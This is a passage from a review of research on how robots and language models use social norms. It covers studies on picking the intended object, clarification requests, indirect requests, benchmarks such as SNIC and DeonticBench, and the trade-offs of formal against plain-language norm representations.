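*Social Norms Guide Reference Resolution* (Abrams and Scheutz, 2022) tested whether people use norms in this way, with 50 native English speakers in the United States. Each person read four pairs of short scenes, and the two scenes in each pair had the same two candidates. In one scene, a shoe and a spoon are on a dining table just before dinner. Someone says "remove it", and someone else removes the shoe. In the matching scene, the shoe and spoon are on a worktable in a leather shop, and an employee removes the spoon. Participants judged whether the removed object was the correct one and chose a reason for their answer.

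| Scene | Choice in the scene | People who agreed (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Dining room | Shoe | 48 |
| Leather shop | Spoon | 41 |
| Home bathroom | Toothbrush | 46 |
| Bookstore | Magazine | 36 |
| Taxi | Back seat | 50 |
| Friend's car | Front seat | 48 |
| Boardroom | Seat at the side of the table | 49 |
| Library | Seat at the head of the table | 43 |

90% of the answers agreed with the choice. The most common reason, given in about two thirds of the answers, was that it was typical for the setting. In the bookstore, where both objects were on the floor, 14 people disagreed. A magazine for sale should not be on the floor, but some participants thought the toothbrush was more out of place. Different norms therefore favoured different objects.

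Agreement would probably have been lower if participants had chosen for themselves. They only had to accept the choice made by the person in the scene, which was always the one Abrams and Scheutz expected. Abrams and Scheutz used this design because people in a pilot study tended to pick what they would have wanted, ignoring what the person in the scene would have done. "Typical for the setting" also covers more than norms in Malle and colleagues' sense. Abrams and Scheutz deliberately included conventions such as sitting in the back of a taxi, which may be only a habit that nobody demands.

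They then gave four of the scenes to five programs, with the objects in both orders. Three were coreference tools, which find the words in a text that refer to the same thing, and two were versions of the language model GPT-3. The programs linked "it" to the right object in only 6 of 40 attempts, and most often linked it to both objects at once.

Even the correct answers showed little understanding of the setting. CoreNLP, the most successful tool, got three of eight answers right, but in the bookstore and bathroom it always chose the object mentioned first. The larger GPT-3 model, Davinci, chose the toothbrush in both places, which was right in the bathroom and wrong in the bookstore. Swapping the order and the setting was therefore a good test, because either program could have looked competent on a single scene.

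### A robot that picks the right mug

In 2024, a robot put some of these ideas into practice. Abrams, Thierauf and Scheutz, in *Robots That Perform Norm-Based Reference Resolution*, first showed 54 people pictures of mugs and asked them to click on the one that somebody would take:

| Situation | Expected mug | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Two friends in a café, each with a mug | One's own | 98.1% |
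| A waiter comes to the table | The empty one | 96.2% |
| A friend is about to knock over his coffee | The friend's | 88.8% |
| Someone is cleaning up a kitchen | A dirty one | 81.4% |
| Someone is cooking in the same kitchen | A clean one | 88.8% |

These people chose a mug themselves, which makes the result more convincing than if they had only agreed with somebody else's choice. Both kitchen scenes used the same picture, so only the task can explain why people switched from dirty mugs to clean ones.

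When someone tells the robot "Hand me the mug", a parser turns the words into an instruction to grasp a mug, without specifying which one. The robot lists every mug it knows about as a candidate. A Prolog program then checks each candidate against norms that specify an action, a kind of object, a setting and a task. For example, a prohibition excludes dirty mugs when the task is serving, while a prescription selects them when the task is cleaning. Even if there is only one candidate, the program checks whether handling it would violate a norm.

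The norms form a simple hierarchy, in which avoiding danger outranks leaving other people's things alone. The program represents this as an exception in the lower-ranking norm. In simplified notation:

¬belongs_to(X, robot), touches(A), ¬danger(X) ⇒ F A(X)

Suppose the speaker owns two mugs of hot coffee, one of them close to the edge of the table, and says "Move the mug". The ban rules out the mug in the safe position but doesn't apply to the one near the edge, so the robot moves that one.

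However, the exception only lifts a ban and does not express the duty to prevent an accident. Abrams, Thierauf and Scheutz observe that an owner who asks somebody to move a mug may be permitting them to touch it. If the program included this second exception, the ban would apply to neither mug, since the speaker owns both. The robot would then need a positive reason to choose the one near the edge.

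In a demonstration, a mobile robot with an arm responded correctly to "Grab the mug" in four contexts: cleaning, cooking, serving and drinking. But Abrams, Thierauf and Scheutz told it what the task was, so it skipped step 2. They also compared the approach with GPT-3, which chose the clean mug for serving but chose it again when the task changed to cleaning. They expected better language models to get such cases right, but argued that explicit rules would still make a robot's choices easier to check.

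### When a question implies consent

If several candidates remain, asking which one the speaker means can give the wrong impression. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, describe a robot that a person tells to punch "the student". There are two students, so the robot asks whether the person means Alice or Bob. When the person says Alice, the robot refuses because punching her is forbidden. But people normally ask only for information they need, so the question suggested that the robot was willing to punch one of them, and refusing to punch Alice leaves it unclear whether it would punch Bob. In earlier experiments, people who saw such exchanges became more likely to think that the robot would consider the action permissible, and they also judged the action more permissible themselves.

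The problem comes from the order of the steps. Many robots ask for clarification as soon as they find an ambiguity, before they check any norms. Jackson and Williams's robot instead simulates each interpretation first and looks for forbidden actions, forbidden states and practical obstacles. What it does next depends on how many interpretations pass:

- If none passes, it explains why it can't carry out any of them.
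- If one passes, it tells the speaker that it assumes they meant this one, and starts.
- If several pass, it asks about those and does not mention the others.

An experiment with human participants indicated that this corrected both false impressions. The second rule gives speakers the benefit of the doubt, which Jackson and Williams admit is sometimes undeserved. As a result, the robot may do something the speaker didn't want, though nothing it knows to be forbidden. Announcing the assumption gives the speaker a chance to object.

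The method treats each interpretation as either acceptable or not. That works for the norm against punching students, but norms about mugs are weaker. If the only clean mug is upstairs, a speaker in a hurry might prefer a dirty one, and a robot that had already excluded the dirty one would not mention it.

### Polite requests

People also phrase requests indirectly. "Could you pass me a mug?" is literally a question about the listener's abilities. Linguists call this an indirect speech act, an utterance whose intended meaning differs from its literal one. *Can you pass that tool?* (2025) gives the example "This soup needs salt", which may be an opinion, a request for the salt, or both. Briggs, Williams and Scheutz (2017) found in experiments that people tend to give robots indirect instructions too, especially in settings with strong conventions. A robot therefore has to recognise that "Could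 you pass me a mug?" is a request before it can look for the right mug.

Sarathy, Tsuetaki and colleagues studied utterances whose main meaning switches between direct and indirect after a slight change in the situation, in *Reasoning Requirements for Indirect Speech Act Interpretation*. "I could use some water" is probably an order when a customer says it to a waiter. Between two people exercising at a gym, it may just mean that the speaker is thirsty.

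Wen, Siddiqui and Williams (2020), in *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms*, represent such interpretations as rules with uncertainty intervals:

utterance ∧ context ⇒^[α, β] intention

These rules are closer to constitutive norms, since they specify that saying one thing counts as requesting another in a certain context. They do not require or forbid anything. Ordinary politeness norms, such as not giving a waiter blunt orders, explain why speakers choose indirect forms.

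To learn the intervals, Wen and colleagues first asked 163 people what the speaker might mean by sentences such as "I could use some noodles". The answers contained 25 different intentions. In a second experiment, 37 people imagined being a waiter or not, in a restaurant or at a friend's house, and marked the plausible meanings of five sentences. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle's algorithm for learning norms, which averages old and new evidence, then calculated the intervals. For "Can you get some noodles?", said to a waiter, some of the results were:

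| Interpretation | People who accepted it | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker wants the hearer to get them noodles | 83.8% | [0.572, 0.840] |
| The speaker wants to order noodles | 62.2% | [0.453, 0.721] |
| The speaker is asking permission to have noodles | 27% | [0.194, 0.461] |

If the robot accepts every rule whose interval is centred above 0.5, it learns 115 rules. If the threshold is raised to 0.81, it learns only six, and under all six the sentence counts as a request to get noodles. One of them covers "Will you get me some noodles?" in any context, with the interval [0.88, 0.96]. At this threshold, "I need you to get me some noodles" counts as a request only when the hearer is a waiter or in a restaurant.

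The threshold favours general rules, though. A rule for waiters is based on only about half as many answers as a rule for everybody, which keeps the centre of its interval closer to 0.5. In the table, nearly 84% of people accepted the most popular interpretation, but its interval is centred at about 0.71, so the rule fails the stricter test. A robot using this threshold would reject some rules for lack of evidence, even though people agreed with them.

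### SNIC

By 2026, language models were much better than GPT-3, and *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab et al., 2026) introduced a larger test, SNIC (Situated Norms in Context). It contains 9,000 written scenes in which the object a speaker means depends on a norm.

The researchers began with 120 handmade scenes. In one, a person who is cooking asks a robot for "the spatula". The scene has seven objects, including two dirty spatulas and a clean one. The relevant norm is that one should cook with clean tools, so the expected answer is the clean spatula. The researchers asked 210 people which object the speaker meant and collected nine or ten responses per scene. Participants could select more than one object.

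They kept only the 51 scenes in which the expected object received the most votes or tied for the most. Even in these, people often disagreed:

| Norm | Scenes | Chose only the expected object | Chose it with others | Did not choose it | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve with clean kitchen items | 16 | 58.6% | 33.1% | 8.3% | 0.215 |
| Clean dirty items | 10 | 48.9% | 34.1% | 17.0% | 0.166 |
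| Cook with clean tools | 6 | 57.9% | 24.6% | 17.5% | 0.073 |
| Do not serve with decorative items | 2 | 52.9% | 29.4% | 17.6% | −0.113 |
| Do not clean items that someone is using | 2 | 64.7% | 23.5% | 11.8% | −0.112 |
| When cleaning, deal with hazards first | 4 | 37.1% | 42.9% | 20.0% | 0.033 |
| In general, deal with hazards first | 3 | 41.4% | 34.5% | 24.1% | −0.074 |
| When tidying, put hazards before dirty items | 3 | 37.0% | 44.4% | 18.5% | −0.058 |
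| When tidying a library, put dirty items on the floor before books | 5 | 31.1% | 40.0% | 28.9% | −0.013 |

Across all 460 answers, half named only the expected object, about a third named it along with others, and 16% left it out. Norms clearly influenced people, but often did not narrow the choice to one object. If a third of listeners think several objects could be meant, a robot should probably ask which one the speaker means.

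Fleiss' κ uses the same scale as Krippendorff's α, where 0 means chance agreement. The values near zero are hard to interpret. Suppose 84% of the answers to every scene include the expected object. Two people would agree on whether to include it with probability 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73, but κ would be about 0 because its estimate of chance agreement uses the same 84%. The percentages are therefore better evidence of disagreement than κ.

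A program then turned the 51 scenes into 9,000 by varying the objects and settings, and no people checked the new scenes. Each row of the table got 1,000 scenes, so the two original scenes about decorative items, which rest on 17 answers, count as much in the final scores as the 16 about serving.

Twelve language models answered the questions under three conditions. They received only the description, the description with a Prolog version of the scene, or both of these with a list of the norms. Some of the scores were:

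| Model | Description | With Prolog | With Prolog and norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.98% | 59.62% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.58% | 51.41% | 93.57% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 44.78% | 45.05% | 80.35% |
| Granite-3 2B | 27.52% | 46.65% | 60.66% |
| Llama-3 3B | 33.71% | 12.01% | 26.6% |
| Average of all twelve | 45.0% | 43.6% | 70.5% |

The Prolog version made little difference on average, though it improved some models' results and worsened others'. It lists the setting, the task, the people, and the objects with their properties, but no norms, so the result provides no evidence on whether deontic formulas would help a language model.

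### Finding the norm or guessing the answer key

Abrams and colleagues conclude that language models have weak knowledge of unstated social norms but can follow norms they are given. The large gain in the last column fits this conclusion. The models still had to pick the relevant norm from the list and apply it to the scene, which GPT-4.1 almost always did.

But the list contained the norms that the researchers had used to decide the correct answers, so it shows a model which of several reasonable interpretations will be scored as correct. For the two categories about conflicts, the rule also specifies which consideration comes first, so the model doesn't have to resolve the conflict itself.

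People did not see the list, and only half of their answers named the expected object alone, so GPT-4.1's 57% without the list is not obviously worse. The comparison is rough, because people could select several objects and answered only the original scenes. A fairer test would also show people the list. If their scores rose sharply too, the models' gain from the list would reflect the ambiguity of the scenes more than any gap in the models' knowledge.

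Eleven of the models also answered the 51 original scenes and scored between 39% and 69%. Llama-3 3B got about 67% right, twice its score on the expanded set. Abrams and colleagues infer that the expansion added useful difficulty, but some of the new scenes may simply have less obvious answers.

Some errors may come from simple biases toward certain objects. Models that did well at choosing clean tools for cooking tended to do badly at prioritizing hazards over dirty items. Abrams and colleagues suggest that the models rank the norms wrongly, but a model biased toward clean objects would produce the same pattern, much as Davinci chose the toothbrush wherever it was.

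The models are also old. Apart from the two from OpenAI, all were small, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and ran in a compressed form. *NormAct* provides evidence from newer models on a related task, planning actions in simulated scenes. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the relevant norm in 24.7% of trials without a hint, 43.9% when told its general category and 63.8% when told the rule. Further tests with Gemini 3 Pro compared different kinds of help:

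| Help | Trials that followed the norm |
|---|---|
| None | 21.6% |
| Five general norms from a large database | 24.5% |
| A description of the relevant objects and their positions | 67.1% |
| The specific rule | 70.4% |

The description mentioned no norm but helped nearly as much as the rule. Gemini 3 Pro therefore seems to have learned many of the norms but missed the facts in the picture that made them relevant. Missing visual facts cannot explain the low scores on SNIC, where the text already labels each mug as clean or dirty.

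Following a stated norm was also harder in *NormAct* than in SNIC. When the task involved used dishes, the three models never washed them without a hint, and did so in only 42.7% of trials when told the rule. Choosing an object from a list is easier than adding an extra duty to a plan, so GPT-4.1's 99.6% on SNIC does not show that a robot would reliably follow a norm once it had identified the right one.

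### How new is the idea?

Abrams and colleagues overstate the gap when they write that the application of formal norms to reference resolution "remains unexplored". Sarathy and Scheutz, who also co-wrote the SNIC study, used formal norms to interpret "pass it to me" seven years earlier. Jackson and Williams checked the possible meanings of an ambiguous command against forbidden actions in 2020, and the 2024 robot used Prolog norms to choose between mugs.

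Formal norms have arguably had few serious tests on this task. The 2019 system handled three short dialogues in a kitchen, and the 2024 robot handled a few scenes with mugs. In both cases, the researchers wrote the norms by hand and specified the task.

The SNIC study tested only language models, although its Prolog scenes would be easy to combine with Prolog norms. A program with the right nine rules would probably score close to 100%, but the score would mean little because the same rules determined the correct answers. A more useful test would use scenes where people agree on which object the speaker means, and leave the program to work out what the speaker is doing.

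## How well language models judge norms without formal rules

Some researchers want language models to replace hand-written norms because a model can attempt any scene that somebody can describe, whereas a program with nine hand-written rules can handle only the scenes those rules cover.

He, Ranathunga and colleagues (2024) made an early case for using language models to judge norms without formal rules in *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models*. They argue that researchers on normative multi-agent systems have used so many notations for norms that one group cannot easily build on another's work, and that most of the resulting methods have been tried only in simple domains. A language model needs no special notation or list of predicates, and it can draw on everyday knowledge. For example, one norm in their test bans fruit and vegetables that contain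 citric acid from a house. A symbolic monitor would need a list of these foods, but a language model can probably recognise that lemons are banned without one.

To test the idea, researchers generated 80 stories about a family of four from simple events, such as someone entering the study or a phone ringing. Three models judged whether each story violated each of ten household norms. ChatGPT-4 agreed with the majority of three human judges in 86% of cases, Mixtral in 81% and Llama 2 in 58%.

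ChatGPT-4 missed 51% of the violations that people saw, and reported a violation in 4% of the cases where they saw none. Combined with the 86% score, these error rates imply that only about a fifth of the cases were violations, so a program that always answered "no violation" would have scored about 79%, not far below ChatGPT-4. In a household where violations are rare, most of the alarms would be false. If 10 checks in every 1,000 involved a real violation, a monitor with these error rates would find about five of them and raise about 40 false alarms.

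### Three abilities in one verdict

A verdict on a norm can go wrong in different ways, because it depends on several abilities:

- **Valid inference.** If everyone in the library must be quiet and Ana is in the library, then Ana must be quiet.
- **Recognition.** Somebody has to notice that the duty to be quiet applies in a reading room that is hosting a book sale.
- **Agreement with people.** Readers may not mind a whispered phone call, whatever the rule says.

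A system can be good at one of these abilities and bad at another. A theorem prover, for example, performs valid inference perfectly but has neither of the other two. Most tests of language models combine all three in a single score, but some come close to isolating one.

### Drawing conclusions from stated norms

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues tested inference with a benchmark in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (October 2025). In each problem, the model must judge whether a conclusion follows from one or two premises. Half of the problems are normative, with words such as "must" and "permitted", and half are epistemic (about what somebody knows), with words such as "certain" and "might". The two halves share much of their logic. For example, whatever is obligatory is permitted, just as whatever is certain is possible.

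GPT-4o did best of the five models. Its results on the problems with a single premise were:

| Problems | Normative | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| All, without worked examples | 84.2% | 93.8% |
| The eight patterns that both halves share | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| "Must" implies "may" (or "certain" implies "possible") | 56.7% | 91.7% |
| "Not permitted" implies "not obligatory" (or "not possible" implies "not certain") | 100% | 75.0% |
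| All, with worked examples | 97.0% | 92.3% |

The patterns in the third and fourth rows are contrapositives of each other, so they are logically equivalent. A consistent reasoner would accept both, but GPT-4o always accepted one normative version and often rejected the other. This is partly because Ozeki and colleagues sometimes expressed permission as "can choose to". GPT-4o rejected the inference from "You must take care of your health" to "You can choose to take care of your health". Many people would also reject it, because a choice suggests that one may also refuse.

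About two thirds of the overall gap between the normative and epistemic halves comes from three normative patterns about "or", which have no epistemic counterpart. One is Ross's paradox, the inference from "you must mail the letter" to "you must mail the letter or burn it". The benchmark counts this inference as invalid, so a model that followed standard deontic logic perfectly would lose points. GPT-4o gave the benchmark's answer in 40% of these problems without worked examples and in all of them with examples. One of the examples was the letter inference, so GPT-4o may have improved only because it picked up the benchmark's convention.

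GPT-4o's accuracy on the normative problems was 94% when the sentences fitted common sense but 72% when they contradicted it, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children". This matters because an agent that joins a community with unusual rules has to reason correctly from such premises. Given that all first-year students must submit a paper and that Bob is not a first-year student, GPT-4o also tended to conclude that Bob need not submit one. That doesn't follow, because another rule might still require a paper from Bob.

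Newer models have overcome some of these weaknesses. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tests models with the Wason selection task, a classic psychology puzzle. In one version, the rule is that a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled. Four cards, each representing a case, show "blood", "no blood", "gloves" and "no gloves", with the other fact about the case on the back. The solver has to choose the cards that could reveal a violation, "blood" and "no gloves". A norm monitor makes the same choice when it decides which cases to investigate.

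The test had 80 deontic rules and 80 arbitrary ones about letters and numbers. Without worked examples, older kinds of model got between 17.5% and 77.5% of the deontic problems right. Among the models trained to reason before answering, gpt-oss-120b scored 100% and Qwen3-32B 98.8%, but the smaller gpt-oss-20b scored only 67.5%. The two best models scored only 70% and 60% on the arbitrary rules. People also find deontic versions of the puzzle easier, and fewer than one in ten solve the abstract one.

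Real rulebooks are much longer than one sentence. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks that require applying American tax, housing and immigration law or airline baggage rules to a case. OpenAI's o3 had the best score on a hard subset of 35 tax calculations, at 44.4%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 60%. The best score on the hard baggage problems was 90.8%, so long rules are not always too difficult. However, the tax statute runs to about 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and most of its provisions are irrelevant to any one taxpayer.

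### Finding the norm that applies

If the difficulty lies in finding the right provision, a model should do better when it can search the statute. Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DAR* by giving models tools to search a file of the rules, instead of putting the whole text in the prompt. GPT-5.2 improved from 30% to 60% on the hard tax calculations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 36% to 54%. Searching probably explains only part of the gain, because the tools also let the models run Python, which helps with arithmetic. OpenAI's models ran with reasoning switched off, so 60% is not the limit of what they could do.

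Weaker models did worse when given the same tools. Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11%, and on baggage fees every open-source model dropped to nearly zero. They often kept searching without getting closer to the answer, and any attempt that took longer than ten minutes counted as wrong.

Most everyday norms are not written in any file, so an agent has to recognise them from events. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* tested this ability in March 2026 with five norms: knocking before entering a room, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual and offering a seat to an elderly person. Each norm had six short stories. In some, a character followed the norm, with or without praise. In others, a character broke it, and bystanders did nothing, gave gentle advice or scolded the offender. In the last, a bystander also punished people who had failed to object, so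 the story involved a metanorm, a norm on how to respond to violations.

Five models answered eight questions about each story, such as what the norm was and whether anyone had broken it. They then answered the same questions about comic strips of the stories:

| Model | Text | Comic strips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.75% | 92.5% |
| Qwen-2.5VL | 97.5% | 85.4% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 92% | 76.7% |
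| Average of all five | 95.3% | 83.6% |

The stories about metanorms were the hardest, with a median accuracy of 75%. To answer correctly, a model had to keep track of who broke the norm, who objected and who was punished for not objecting.

The high scores on text show that models can follow a story about a familiar norm, but not that they would notice the norm unprompted, because the questions mention that there is one. In many of the stories, a bystander's praise or scolding also reveals the answer. The stories by He and colleagues describe only the events, which may be one reason ChatGPT-4 missed so many violations in them. Two of the researchers also set the correct answers, and outsiders checked only two of the five norms.

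The lower scores on comic strips may be partly due to the drawings. Praise is hard to show in a picture, and at least one strip could also be read as a story about politeness. GPT-4o came first both on the strips it had drawn itself, which might have given it an advantage, and on six that another program drew.

### The effect of the word "must"

Models can also rely too much on the words that usually express a norm. Park and colleagues added words such as "must" or "should" to everyday sentences such as "I play with the boy's cars". GPT-4o classified 2% of the original sentences as deontic, compared with 98% of the altered ones.

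GPT-4o and 100 people also rated how strongly sentences implied an obligation, on a scale with a maximum of 5. Some sentences described everyday actions, and others described what someone does in a role, such as a laboratory technician who keeps samples sealed until testing.

| Sentences | GPT-4o, without "must" | People, without "must" | GPT-4o, with "must" | People, with "must" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
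| Everyday actions | 0.10 | 1.90 | 4.90 | 3.33 |
| Actions in a role | 0.30 | 3.11 | 4.95 | 4.17 |

People's ratings depended on both the word and the situation, while GPT-4o's depended almost entirely on the word. The two scales may not match exactly, since GPT-4o's began at 0 and people's apparently at 1, but the difference between the ratings is too large for this to explain.

The left half of the table may show a more worrying problem for robots than the right half. People inferred a fairly strong duty from the technician's role even when nobody said "must", while GPT-4o inferred almost none. Park and colleagues are mainly concerned with models that infer obligations where there are none, but an agent that recognizes a duty only when someone says "must" would also miss most of the duties that come with a job.

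The 98% figure is partly due to how the question was worded. "I must play with the boy's cars" contains a deontic word, so calling the sentence deontic is not obviously a mistake. When Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without "must". Showing GPT-4o one example of each answer also helped. In one test, this cut the share of altered everyday sentences it labelled as obligations from 62% to 8%.

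The word "must" also had little effect on harder judgements. In 110 scenarios where something prevented a person from meeting an obligation, such as a family emergency on the day they had promised to help at a food bank, adding "must" did not consistently make the models more likely to say that the obligation still stood. The bias therefore seems to affect how models label sentences more than how they weigh reasons. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) found that, in their own writing, models use "should" and "have to" less than people do.

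### Agreeing with people

A model that recognises a norm may still misjudge how much people care about it. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict Americans' average ratings of 555 combinations of a behaviour and a place, such as laughing at a job interview. The 555 participants had each rated a sample of these from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings were. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96%.

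The comparison somewhat favoured the models. People gave their own opinions, while the models tried to predict the average opinion and had five attempts at each scenario, which the researchers averaged. Someone who disagrees with the majority about whistling in a lift may still know what the majority thinks. The result still shows that models have learned a great deal about American manners from text, though they have gaps. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, whereas people rated it at 6.43, perhaps because churchgoers read from prayer books.

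Models are much less accurate about how manners differ between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, September 2026) compared four models with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, covering 15 behaviours in 10 situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all estimated differences between societies that were less than half as large as the real ones. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For the average scenario, the correlation between their estimates and the survey was only 0.23 to 0.33.

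The models did best on kissing and flirting, and badly on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about foreign attitudes to kissing than to reading newspapers. Prompting in local languages helped a little, but none of the models reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic. When the prompt didn't name a society, the models' ratings were close to their ratings for the United States. A robot that relied on such a model in Algiers would therefore need someone to supply the local norms.

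Ratings also leave out the conditions that people attach to norms. Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, give the example that passengers on Danish trains avoid small talk unless the train is late. To capture such conditions, they compared models' free-form advice on 3,023 listeners' dilemmas with the advice of panels on a Danish radio programme. A small model from Mistral agreed with the panels more than GPT-5 did.

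This does not mean that the small model understands Danish norms better. One of the two agreement measures divides the number of shared suggestions by the total number that the model and the panel made, so every extra suggestion lowers a model's score, however sensible it is. The panellists were also public figures on an entertainment programme, and there can be several good ways to deal with a difficult neighbour. Disagreement with a panel is weaker evidence of a mistake than an invalid inference is. Similarly, people also gave many of the "wrong" answers in SNIC.

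### What explicit norms still offer

Explicit norms need not be formulas. A list of rules in plain words is also explicit, and a language model can apply it. A designer therefore has at least three options:

| | Norms left to the model | A list in plain words | Formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | People see verdicts, and any reasons the model writes | Anyone can read and amend the list | Specialists can trace which rule produced a verdict |
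| Consistency | Rewording a question may change the answer | The same risk remains when the model applies the list | The same recorded facts always give the same answer |
| Proof of compliance | Not available | Not available | Possible for the formulas and facts in the system |
| Unforeseen situations | The model can judge them | The model can interpret the list | No verdict outside the vocabulary |
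| Adding a norm | No work if the model already knows it | One sentence | A translation, and often new predicates |

GPT-4o's contradictory answers about obligation and permission illustrate formal logic's advantage in consistency, since a sound prover could not accept an inference and reject its contrapositive. Formulas also let a designer search for conflicts between norms before the system starts, or prove that no plan the robot can choose will break a certain rule. An accuracy score cannot provide such a proof, because a model that is right 98.75% of the time still makes 125 mistakes in 10,000 judgements, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

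Encoding norms as formulas is slow. It is hardly worth the effort for a rule about whispering, because a mistake does little harm and there are too many exceptions to list. Formulas make more sense for a small number of stable rules where a violation could do serious harm and the system can reliably record the relevant facts.

A consistent formula may still encode the wrong rule. Suppose a hospital robot must not hand over medication unless a doctor has approved it, but the formula checks only that some approval exists. The robot could give Ben's pills to Ana, and a prover would correctly confirm that it had satisfied the formula, even though it had broken the rule the hospital meant.

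Such errors are common when language models write the formulas, as they do in systems that join a model to a prover. In *DeonticBench*, Dou and colleagues had models either answer directly or write a program in Prolog, which leaves a record that people can check. Many of the programs ran without error and gave the wrong answer. Writing programs helped with some tasks and hurt with others:

| Hard subset | Model | Direct answer | Prolog, with worked examples |
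|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage fees (accuracy) | GPT-5.2 | 29.9% | 77.9% |
| Yes-or-no tax questions (F1) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

A program that runs but applies the wrong rule is harder to catch than one that fails to run, because it produces no error that could prompt the system to ask a person. Its neat record may also make the answer look more reliable than it is.

Once somebody has noticed the mistake, explicit rules make the correction easier to verify. The hospital can add the patient's name to the condition, rerun the proof and know that the robot will apply the corrected rule in every later case. If the norm exists only in a model's weights, the hospital can change the prompt or retrain the model, but then has to test many cases to find out whether the correction worked.
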